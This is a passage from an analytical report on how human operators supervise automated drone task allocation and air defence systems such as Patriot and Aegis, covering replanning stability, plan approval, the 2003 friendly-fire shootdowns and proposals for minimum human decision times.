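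In a "what if" query, the operator proposes a change and sees the resulting plan before deciding whether to adopt it. This falls between editing by hand and leaving everything to the planner. The calculation is the same as for a contrastive explanation, but the operator can also adopt the alternative.

Operators could also use queries to check the effect of changing a weight. If the operator asked about doubling the weight of task 3 in the three-drone example, the software could show that nothing would change and that B would move only if the weight went above 3. The operator would then not have to try one setting after another.

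In the 2012 experiment, 53% of participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles by hand because they disagreed with the planner's choice. Clare suspects that there was sometimes a good reason for the choice that participants couldn't see, such as a vehicle that would soon need fuel. All three groups could make "what if" queries about the task list, but not about a particular vehicle. A query about a particular vehicle could reveal such a reason if the screen also displayed why a change was impossible. Clare recommends displaying these explanations because operators often had tasks rejected without one.

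Queries take time, especially if the planner's goals differ from the operator's. Each query changes one detail of a plan that still serves the wrong goals, so the operator may need many of them. Clare therefore predicted that people who could change the goals would spend less time replanning, but in the experiment all three groups spent about the same time on the planning screen. One person with the combination interface wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

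Three of the 20 people with adjustable goals also thought the planner favoured some goals over others, even though every selected goal had the same weight. Clare suggests the planner may have worked poorly, but equal weights can let one goal dominate even when the software works as intended. Suppose one plan tracks every target and searches 60% of the area, while another tracks half the targets and searches 70%. With equal weights, the first scores 1.6 and the second 1.2. Tracking determines the result because the plans differ much more in tracking than in area. An operator who wants area to matter more needs to know how much the plans differ on each goal, as well as the weights.

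### Correcting a language model's plan

Operators tend to think more about overall goals and tactics than about numerical weights, according to Hanson and colleagues (cited by Clare and colleagues). Language models let operators state those goals in words. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robotics watched clips of completed tasks and mostly preferred the language-model system to the alternatives. Because they were judging finished tasks, their preferences don't show whether they could have spotted a bad plan beforehand.

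*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the operator more to correct. It first works out which orders of tasks the mission's rules allow, such as rescuing casualties before fighting fires. A language model then proposes alternative sets of subtasks for each task, such as fetching water and spraying it. A separate optimisation program chooses among the alternatives and assigns the subtasks to robots.

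The language model proposes the tasks, the optimiser allocates them to robots, and the operator can override either one. The operator can correct the robots' observations, ask the language model for changes, drag a task or subtask to a different robot, or draw an area to search.

In a simulated emergency at a chemical plant, one operator supervised 40 robots for 11 minutes. The system divided 41 tasks into 155 subtasks, and the operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, although Chen and colleagues call the operator's involvement "sparse". Most of the inputs concerned what the robots had seen or which subtasks they should do, so the total is a poor measure of how often someone needs to move a subtask to another robot.

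Chen and colleagues also had 18 volunteers, three of them experts, plan both manually and with the system. With the system, the average score for plan quality rose from 7.9 to 9.0, and the non-experts' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48. The experts intervened more often than the non-experts, an average of 1.1 times compared with 0.3, and made better plans. Their plans may have been better because of these interventions or because the experts gave the system better instructions.

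In another test, removing human checks cut the score for plan quality from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks from about 98 to 57. This is good evidence that the system needed its operators, but the test removed every kind of check at once, so it doesn't show how much dragging subtasks between robots contributed. A stronger language model might also leave less for people to correct.

When operators give instructions in ordinary language, they may not know which kind of change they have made. The software could respond to "Make task 3 a priority" by doubling the task's weight, which does nothing, by quadrupling it, which moves B, or by fixing a particular drone to the task. The interface should therefore display its interpretation before it computes a plan. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a chat interface in which the pilot accepts a written plan, then a route and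 then a detailed path, and can refine the plan through further messages. A swarm interface would also have to show the allocation for the operator to accept, because a written plan to "search the coast first" doesn't specify which drone will do it.

### Who made the decision?

If an operator fixes drone A to task 1, the log records that a human chose that pairing, but not whether they meant to take drone B off that task or chose how drones B and C would divide the other two tasks.

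If the operator quadruples the weight of task 3, the log shows only that a human set a priority. The planner assigns B to that task, but the two remaining plans tie at 30, so the formula doesn't determine whether A or C gets task 1. If task 1 were an attack and A carried a heavier warhead than C, the order of the drones in a list could determine how much explosive was used, without a person or the objective function having made that choice.

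A "what if" query can leave better evidence, because the log can include both the alternatives on the screen and the one the operator chose. The log is convincing only if the screen showed the differences that mattered. If it showed only a total for each alternative, for example, the operator was not choosing between warheads, even if the alternatives used different ones.

Logs can also misrepresent why an operator refused a strike. When people in the fixed-goals group refused one, the simulator recorded the target as unknown. An investigator could conclude that they doubted its identity, when they were obeying an order not to fire. Operators need a way to refuse a strike without changing anything else.

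None of these experiments directly compared hand reassignment with changing the planner's weights, so the choice has to rest mainly on how the two methods work. Hand edits suit exceptions, such as keeping one drone away from a particular street. Changing the weights is more practical when the priority of a whole class of tasks changes, because reassigning dozens of drones one by one would take too long. But if the operator disagrees because the planner has a wrong value, such as a score for drone B's camera that doesn't account for rain, correcting that value is better than either, because the planner can then use the right value for every task that depends on it and the log will record what the operator knew.

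## How often should the plan change under a human supervisor?

The planner may have reason to replan, or replace the current allocation during a mission, when the operator makes a correction, a new target appears or a drone breaks. Frequent replanning keeps the plan matched to events, but the supervisor has to understand each new plan, and a drone that keeps changing tasks may not finish any of them.

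In the three-drone example, B's value on task 1 is 9. Suppose rain makes this value hard to estimate, and the estimate alternates between 6 and 8. The plan that sends B to task 1 is then worth 17 or 19, while the best plan without that pairing is always worth 18. A planner that updates every ten seconds could swap A and B at every update. Each plan would be best on the latest estimate, but the two drones could spend the mission flying back and forth, which engineers call churning.

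### Measuring stability

Plan stability is how much of an allocation survives a replan. One way to measure the lack of it is the share of drones that change tasks:

churn = drones with a different task ÷ drones with a task in both plans

A drone finishing its task and starting the next one on its list doesn't count as a change. If the planner moves from the greedy 18-point plan to the best plan, A and B swap tasks and C keeps its own, so churn is 67%.

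*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) defines churn as the total change in assignments between two consecutive plans. If that total counts every drone-task pairing that appears or disappears, a swap of tasks between two drones scores 4, because each drone loses one task and gains another. Churn figures from different systems are comparable only if they use the same definition.

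Average churn can also hide the back-and-forth flying that does the most harm. If two of ten drones change tasks in each of five replans, churn is 20% every time, whether all ten drones change once or the same two change five times. Counting reversals, in which a drone returns to a task it recently left, would help as well.

When drones plan among themselves, the plan can change even if nothing around them has. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* tested whether robots that reached a workable allocation kept it until they began to carry it out. Three of the five methods produced a workable and stable allocation in all 100 trials, and a version of the bundle algorithm in which robots don't wait for one another did so in 98. PI, the remaining method, reached a workable allocation in 97 trials but kept it in only 70. A supervisor who approved PI's plans as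 soon as they were workable would have seen more than a quarter of them change. Software could avoid this by displaying a plan only after it has settled.

### Thresholds and penalties

An improvement threshold tells the planner to replace the current plan only if the new one is better by a set percentage, θ:

new score ≥ (1 + θ) × current score

With a 10% threshold, a 20-point plan can replace an 18-point plan, because it needs at least 19.8 points, but it can't replace a 19-point plan, because it would need 20.9. Both changes would be allowed at 5%, the threshold in the 30-person OPS-USERS experiment. In the rain example, a 10% threshold would stop the swapping, since each swap improves the total by only about 6%.

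The planner must recalculate the current plan's score before comparing it with a new plan's. Suppose a plan for drones A, B and C is worth 20 points, and B drops out. The old plan is now worth only 11 points, and the best plan for A and C is worth 14, an improvement of 27%. If the planner compared 14 with the original 20, it would never adopt the new plan.

Percentage thresholds work badly for large swarms. If 50 drones have assignments worth 10 points each, a 10% threshold means the planner needs a gain of 50 points to change the plan. Moving one drone to a much better task might gain 8, so the planner would leave it where it is until enough other improvements had built up. It might then move dozens of drones at once, which is hard for a supervisor to follow.

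A switching penalty avoids this by charging for each drone that changes tasks:

maximise (plan's score − λ × number of drones that change tasks)

The planner subtracts λ points from a plan's score for each change, so swapping A and B subtracts 2λ. If λ is 0.75, the penalty for the swap is 1.5 points. The planner then doesn't swap A and B for the one-point gains that the rain produces, but it still makes the swap that raises the total from 18 to 20. The penalty also breaks ties in favour of fewer changes. After B drops out, keeping A on task 2 and moving C to task 1 scores 14, and so does moving both drones, so the planner moves only C.

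For one-to-one plans, the switching penalty adds almost no computation. The planner subtracts λ from every value in the table except those of the current pairings, then solves the problem as usual with the Hungarian method or an auction. The resulting plan is the best one only when the penalty is counted, so a supervisor who asks why a drone isn't on a better task needs to know that the penalty was the reason.

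*Progress-Based Fault Detection* penalizes changes to assignments expressed as fractions, and argues for making the penalty proportional to the size of each change instead of its square. With squares, one complete change adds a penalty of 1, but ten changes of a tenth each add only 0.1 in total, so the planner tends to adjust many robots slightly. With a proportional penalty, both add 1, and the planner tends to change only the few assignments it needs to, which the paper describes as easier to interpret. When each drone either has a task or doesn't, the two penalties are the same.

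Neither a threshold nor a penalty distinguishes a false improvement from a small real one. If B's value on task 1 really has risen from 6 to 8, both rules keep the swarm from gaining a point. *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (2009) addresses the cause of false improvements by making the bundle algorithm less sensitive to sensor noise.

### Frozen tasks and minimum intervals

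A planner can also freeze tasks that are about to start. For example, a drone might keep any task due to begin within the next 30 seconds. This prevents changes when they are most disruptive and gives the supervisor a short period in which the plan is certain. The bundle algorithm can do something similar by releasing only the last tasks on each drone's list when it replans.

*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) combines freezing with penalties. When conditions on a building site change, the planner cannot change the robot or time of any completed or ongoing task. For the remaining tasks, it minimises the completion times plus a penalty for changing a task's robot and another for changing its time. The time penalty would also be useful for drones, because a later arrival can change who is at risk.

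Freezing has a drawback if the frozen plan is wrong. If A is about to start task 1 when the planner finds the 20-point plan, a freeze keeps the total at 18. That may be acceptable when the task is taking a photograph, but a freeze must never prevent a human from stopping an attack.

The simplest remedy is a minimum interval, T, between replans. This guarantees the supervisor at least that long with each plan, but it delays the response to an event at a random moment by T/2 on average. With a two-minute interval, the average delay is one minute, during which a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 1.2 km.

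It therefore makes sense to let important events override the interval. *Progress-Based Fault Detection* computes a new allocation when a robot's health status changes, and otherwise only at long, regular intervals. It bars a robot from critical tasks only after confirming a fault, so a robot that is only suspected of one can keep its work. This is sensible for a drone slowed by a gust of wind, but a failing drone will keep its task for longer.

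### Prompts every 30, 45 and 120 seconds

These rules limit how often the plan changes, and a separate setting can limit how often the software prompts a person to look at it. Cummings and colleagues studied this setting with the OPS-USERS prompts described earlier. Rapid replanning increased the operators' workload and worsened overall performance.

Nine of the 31 participants consistently followed the prompts. At least a third ignored the preset intervals, according to a later paper by Clare and colleagues. Those who instead replanned rapidly on their own initiative kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Each visit to the planning screen takes time away from identifying targets, and a new task list may redirect vehicles before they finish their current tasks.

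The evidence for an effect of the prompting rate is fairly convincing because the researchers set the rate and each person tried all three rates. The comparison between groups is weaker, since people who were struggling may have been more likely to ignore the prompts. People who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft.

The planner frustrated about 35% of participants. Clare's 2010 thesis quotes one who wrote that "the algorithm does its own thing most of the time". Prompting such participants less often does not help them much. Even when prompts came only every 120 seconds, operators generally replanned sooner. Clare and colleagues suggest boredom as a possible reason, but operators who disagreed with the current plan would also have had good reason not to wait.

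### Letting operators set the pace

Clare and colleagues then gave 29 people who had used the simulator before a dial that set the time between prompts from one second to six minutes, or turned the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute missions, one starting with the dial at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120.

| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Median of the average interval | People who ended with prompts off |
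|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 2 |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 1 |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 1 |

Operators used the dial in 62% of the missions, but the starting value strongly influenced the settings they chose. A designer who picks a default is therefore choosing the interval for many operators, even if they can change it.

The starting value had no significant effect on how often, on average, operators opened new plans. Yet they found the fewest targets and tracked them least well when the starting value was 30 seconds, and they destroyed more hostile targets at 45 seconds than at either other value. If operators opened plans about equally often in all three missions, the number of plans they reviewed can't easily explain these differences. The alerts may have interrupted other work even when operators didn't respond to them.

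Unlike in the earlier experiment, workload did not differ significantly between the three starting values. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators used the dial to keep their workload manageable. This is plausible, but the participants were also more practised, and 29 people may be too few to detect a modest difference. The dial did not improve overall performance.

How often the plan should change also depends on the mission. Maere, Clare and Cummings found in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. A commander who cares most about keeping sight of a convoy should probably accept fewer replans than one who wants to destroy it quickly.

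None of these settings limited how often the vehicles traded tasks among themselves. At the six-minute setting, an operator would see fewer proposals, but the allocation could still change many times between them. The experiments are therefore good evidence about interruptions but much weaker evidence about whether people can follow an unstable allocation. To test that, researchers could give operators plans of equal quality that reassign tasks more or less often, then ask after each replan where a particular drone is going and why.

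### Trust, bad weather and broken vehicles

How often people replan also depends on how much they trust the planner. According to Clare's 2013 thesis, operators with low trust may spend too much time replanning or adjusting the schedule, but too much trust is also harmful. People who often played computer games were more likely to trust the planner too much. Those whom Clare encouraged to start with less trust performed 10% better than those encouraged to trust it more. So gamers may cooperate well with a planner and still benefit from a warning not to trust it too much.

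A simulator can make planners look more reliable than they are, because designers choose which surprises to include. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) therefore also examined outdoor flight tests, in which environmental uncertainty and vehicle failures affected how well a person and a planner worked together. Clare's later thesis lists weather changes, vehicle failures, unexpected target movements and new objectives as events that are difficult for planners to handle.

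A failed drone makes the current plan impossible, so the planner should replace it even if the supervisor has had only five seconds to read it. When the weather is uncertain, the planner should change the plan less, because it may be responding to errors in its own estimates. A single replanning interval would be too long for failures or too short for uncertain weather. The screen could also show the cause of each replan, since "drone B has lost its engine" explains most of a new allocation.

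### Approving a plan that is still changing

If the planner produces a new plan every 30 seconds and an operator needs 45 seconds to read one, every approval comes too late. Approvals can also come too late when replans are irregular. If replans arrive at random, 45 seconds apart on average, and reading takes 30 seconds, the operator will finish reading before the plan changes only 51% of the time. With an average of two minutes between replans, this rises to 78%.

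An approval should therefore apply to one numbered version of the plan. If the planner has replaced that version by the time the operator presses the button, the software should reject the approval and highlight what has changed. Otherwise, the log will record that a human approved an allocation that was never on the screen. Alternatively, the software can freeze the proposal while the operator reads it, and the drones can continue with the last approved plan. This gives the operator time, but the proposal becomes less accurate the longer they take.

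In the other approach, the operator approves limits on changes instead of each plan. An operator might allow the planner to reassign up to two drones without approval, as long as neither is within 30 seconds of its task and neither crosses the town. The planner could then react immediately to most events, and the operator would review only changes outside those limits.

Such limits need careful wording. In the three-drone example, if each replan could reassign only one drone, the planner could never get from the greedy plan to the best one, because A and B have to be reassigned together. If each replan may reassign two of ten drones, five replans could still give every drone a different task without breaking the limit. It is safer to count changes from the last plan a human approved, so that the planner needs new approval once the allocation differs too much from that plan.

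Approving each plan gives the operator a specific allocation to judge, which is worth the delay when the drones differ in ways that matter to the task and there is time to review the plan. In searches by similar drones, most swaps are harmless, so the operator can instead approve limits within which the software may change the plan. Those limits then have to rule out every harmful allocation.

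## What do humans approve when air defence software pairs weapons with targets?

Air defence crews have decades of experience both in approving engagements one at a time and in setting limits within which software may fire by itself. At least 89 states operate air defence systems (Bode and Watts, *Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021). In the best-documented systems, a human approves a target or a class of targets, and software then chooses the launcher.

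### From radar contact to launch

The US Army's Patriot system defends against aircraft and missiles. Two operators sit in a control station that receives data from a radar and sends commands to the launchers. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on the system for more than 35 years when he described it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The table combines his account with those of Bode and Watts and of Kahn and colleagues.

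| Step | What the software does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks up an object on radar | Apply outside information, such as reports from other units |
| Track | Calculates the object's speed and path | Watch whether the path changes |
| Classify | Labels the object as a type of aircraft or missile and displays a symbol | Question the label, or identify the object by hand |
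| Rank threats | Puts the threats in order using preset rules | In semi-automatic mode, choose which to engage |
| Pair | Selects a launcher and sends data to a missile | Put launchers on standby so that they can't fire |
| Engage | Fires, with or without approval depending on the mode | Start or stop the engagement, or abort the missile in flight |

Classification depends on how the object flies, where it came from and whether it follows the rules for that airspace. The system also sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) radio signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

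Ranking can mean not firing at a missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US-led forces didn't fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land, according to a military spokesperson cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Software can pair weapons with a target after a human has decided to engage it. In one description that Bode and Watts quote, the control station selects the launcher once someone has made that decision. In another, of whole networks of air defence systems, the weapon system is chosen before the attack is confirmed, and that system then pairs its own weapons with the target. A commander could therefore approve which battery fires without seeing which launcher or missile it will use.

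The pairing also includes how many missiles to fire. Patriot automatically offers three firing options, according to UPI (2003). One is a salvo of two missiles, fired one after the other to make a kill more likely.

### Starting an engagement or only stopping it

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. An operator who does nothing may therefore let a real threat through in semi-automatic mode, or let Patriot kill a friendly pilot in automatic mode if the system has misidentified the aircraft.

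The difference between approval and veto shrinks when there is very little time. Bode and Watts argue that a required approval can become little more than a brief chance to veto. The Russian-made Tor system can reportedly launch eight seconds after identifying a target, which leaves an operator little time to do more than agree or object.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that level of automation reasonable for Safeguard, but Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

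That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts note that a congressional report later put the overall rate below 9%, so the Army's growing trust rested partly on disputed results. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

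### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

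The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. The Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Other safeguards failed. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery didn't have the codes for a second form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a limited picture of the airspace.

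The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on recognising generic threats instead of false alarms. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision, according to Bode and Watts.

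### The F-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no battery could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that the system labelled a ballistic missile. Hawley reports that the tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type with its own seeker. With no missile to find, the seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

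In this account, the human approved a change in the launchers' status, and the system treated it as permission to fire. The safeguard made a routine order count as approval to engage, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

The official account instead suggests an intentional launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a US Central Command summary, which states that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery to launch status. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had mistaken the F-18 for an Iraqi missile.

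In the official version, the director intended to shoot at a missile that didn't exist, whereas in Hawley's version, the director didn't intend to shoot at all. A log of the order to ready the launchers couldn't show which version is right, because the order would be the same in both.

### What a review of the pairing could have caught

Both shootdowns began with a mistake about what counted as a threat, and checking the pairing would probably not have exposed it. Launching a Patriot interceptor was a sensible response to an incoming anti-radiation missile, and nothing about the launcher or the interceptor would have shown that the target was a Tornado. The weapon-target formula described earlier has the same limitation, because it takes the list of targets and their values as given.

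UPI reported that the Navy believed a two-missile salvo had hit the F-18. If each missile has an 80% chance of destroying its target, firing two raises the chance to 96%. That is a good reason to fire two at an incoming missile, but it also cuts a misidentified pilot's chance of escape from 20% to 4%. A reviewer could have questioned the number of missiles, but one who believed the F-18 was a missile would still have chosen to fire two.

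The type of interceptor may have mattered more. Hawley's account implies that an interceptor with its own seeker can be dangerous when the track is false, because it may find something else nearby. A reviewer who knew this could have asked whether any friendly aircraft were near the planned interception, which would have been useful even if they had no doubt about the label.

A review might have helped mainly by delaying the launch. In the Tornado's case, a short delay could have given the software enough time to correct itself. If a display showed the latest moment at which a launch would still protect the battery, crews would know how long they could safely wait.

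### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. At least eight of these engagements succeeded, and none of the missiles caused damage.

US units engaged only nine real missiles, so their two mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of their 11 engagements. That figure is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to believe a missile symbol than the rate per friendly flight, which makes the system seem very safe at roughly one shootdown in 20,000 (two in about 41,000 flights). The share of missile symbols that were false may have been even higher than 18%, because crews also saw false tracks that they didn't fire at.

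The Army had reason to expect such errors. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and information about it didn't reach the crews' training. Crews practised routines until they could perform them well, but this didn't prepare them to judge ambiguous tracks. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its culture encouraged "trusting the system without question".

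Hawley's team reached these conclusions in 2004 by reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train and operate. This method can't measure how much each factor contributed. Hawley had also warned about automation in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he might see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the software.

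*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, made through conscious problem solving. An operator who simply follows the system's recommendation doesn't meet this standard, even if the system requires a button press. US forces had long required positive human control without clearly defining it, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

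Hawley and colleagues recommend training crews in the routines first and then in how to adapt when the automation is wrong. The Defense Science Board wanted exercises with confusing situations and surprises. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's labels and added cases like those of 2003 to the training. However, Hawley found that training had not got much longer and that crews still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

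Tighter control can also keep a battery from firing in time. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is coming. The batteries didn't fire again during the invasion, but there were no more missiles to stop, so nobody learned whether the new rule would have led to deaths.

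### Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on warships. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare how the two services use very similar automation. Both systems can either wait for a human to start an engagement or fire automatically.

Aegis crews can also automate individual parts of identification. One setting sends IFF signals to everything in a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes false tracks such as those caused by weather. This lets a crew automate routine work without giving up the decision to fire. By contrast, Hawley considers Patriot's automatic engagement mode mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence it.

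The larger difference is between the two organisations. Several qualified sailors help to identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also told crews who were short of time to assume that a contact without the correct reply was an enemy. A similar assumption led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

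Emphasising human judgement didn't prevent an even deadlier mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. They would have done better to trust the ship's Aegis system, which had correctly identified a climbing civilian one.

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both aviators ejected safely. The ship's strike group had been in the Red Sea for only a week and had just faced a volley of drones and cruise missiles from the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown, and a near miss with another aircraft,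 to many problems, some systemic.

A few accidents in very different wars can't show which approach is safer. That would require knowing how many tracks each service's crews assessed and how many wrong engagements they stopped. The cases show that crews can fail by trusting a label too much because it looks correct, or by ignoring one that is correct.

### Is human control only nominal?

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has made human control "meaningless" in some situations. Operators have too little time and information to deliberate, and each new automated function leaves them with less to decide. Bode and Watts also worry that states have come to accept this reduced role as normal without openly debating it. They argue that real control requires an operator to understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and to be able to question its choices.

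Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four cases in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In one case, an Iranian Tor crew destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data and could not reach superiors for permission. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse the two.

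This case supports their claim that a human decision can mean very little. It is weaker evidence that automation caused the problem, since a person apparently made the mistake that the software would have avoided. All four cases are also failures. If operators regularly stop wrong engagements, the analysis leaves out those successes, so it can show how human control fails but not how often.

Defenders of automation reply that people are too slow for modern missiles. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that given such speeds and reaction times, "there's no other answer" than artificial intelligence. Hawley, despite his criticisms, agrees that a large missile attack could overwhelm crews who insist on controlling each engagement too closely.

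If there is no time for judgement during an attack, people can still exercise it beforehand by choosing the mode, setting the criteria and training the crew. The Tornado case suggests that these preparations give people real control, because someone could have spent days adapting the missile criteria to Iraq's weapons, and this might have prevented the shootdown without any action by the crew. But Bode and Watts explain that narrow criteria can miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from a different angle. People have to decide how to balance the risk of missing a missile against the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

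The F-18 case shows that settings chosen in advance give a commander control only if the people issuing orders know what the settings are and how they interact. Even then, the commander has approved a rule for a class of objects, and a person or software must still determine whether the object on the screen belongs to that class.

### A minimum of five seconds

In 2026, ARI, a US policy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay.

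ARI bases the five-second figure mainly on a laboratory study of automated driving and a 2011 report on identifying friendly forces in combat. It concludes that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds is therefore a compromise near the lower end of the useful range. It is doubtful that a figure for drivers applies to air defence, because a driver looks at a familiar kind of scene, while a Patriot operator sees a symbol and may need to contact another unit to learn what it represents.

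The proposal also relies on the 2003 shootdowns. According to ARI, the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put it at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the case is a poor argument for a five-second rule, because the crew had about twelve times as long and still fired. They needed better information and a reason to doubt the label. ARI accepts that, besides time, operators need training, a clear display and a culture in which they feel responsible for the decision.

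Patriot and similar systems provide much of ARI's evidence that human supervision fails, but they are also likely candidates for an exemption. The rule might therefore be most useful for attacking drones, for which a few seconds are often available. Delay is dangerous in missile defence because a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers 5 km in five seconds.

Even so, the rule could be a useful default, because developers and commanders would have to justify removing the human decision, rather than others having to argue for restoring it.

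### Approving a whole raid

A delay for each target is impractical when many drones arrive together. If 30 drones attack and an operator spends five seconds on each, the last approval comes after two and a half minutes. Drones flying at 50 metres per second would cover 7.5 km in that time. If all 30 five-second windows run at once, the operator has an average of one sixth of a second per drone.

Crews can avoid this by approving targets as a group. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis already work this way, since a human permits the system to engage anything that meets certain criteria. However, crews can overlook one wrong label among many right ones. If software classifies each object correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a group of 30 has a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake. An operator could reduce this risk by approving only the clear cases together,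 such as small drones coming from enemy territory, and reviewing the others one by one.

Pairing also becomes more important in a raid. With 30 drones and 20 interceptors, the pairing determines which ten drones get through, or whether the battery has any interceptors left for a second wave. A human check could be useful if the person knew that a more dangerous missile attack was likely to follow, or that an interceptor's path crossed the route of returning aircraft.

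There may be more pairings to choose from in future because the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System links radars and launchers that used to work as separate units, so several kinds of interceptor may be able to reach the same target. Sharing radar data could also address a problem the Defense Science Board identified in 2003, when a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". A crew with access to other radars might have recognised the Tornado.

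Newer AI could make it harder to set the criteria for a group in advance. ARI notes that older systems such as Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so investigators can trace an error to its source. The British inquiry could identify the missile criteria as too broad because people had written them down. A machine-learning model learns from examples how to classify objects, so a commander who approves "all hostile drones" may have no list of criteria to inspect. The commander would have to rely on tests of how the model labels different objects, including friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

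## Does an approval still hold when the swarm reassigns a target after losses?

An air defence crew can approve an engagement and let software choose the launcher. An attacking swarm can work the same way, but the enemy may shoot down some of its drones before they reach their targets. The surviving drones then have to divide up the targets again.

Suppose the tasks in the three-drone example are military targets that a human has approved. The plan sends A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3. If the enemy shoots down A, the best remaining plan, which scores 13, keeps B on target 1, moves C to target 2 and drops target 3. The drones can agree on a new plan within moments by exchanging bids again.

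C's move adds only one point, since B and C would score 12 if both kept their original targets. A commander might give up that point if C carries a heavier warhead than A and target 2 is next to a clinic. Whether C may switch without new approval depends on what the human approved. The human could have approved each pairing of drone and target, the list of targets, an effect such as stopping enemy rocket fire, or any target of a certain type within a set area and time.

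### Approving each pairing

If the human approved each pairing, the permission to attack target 2 ends when A is lost. B and C may continue towards their own targets, but C needs a new approval before it can switch targets.

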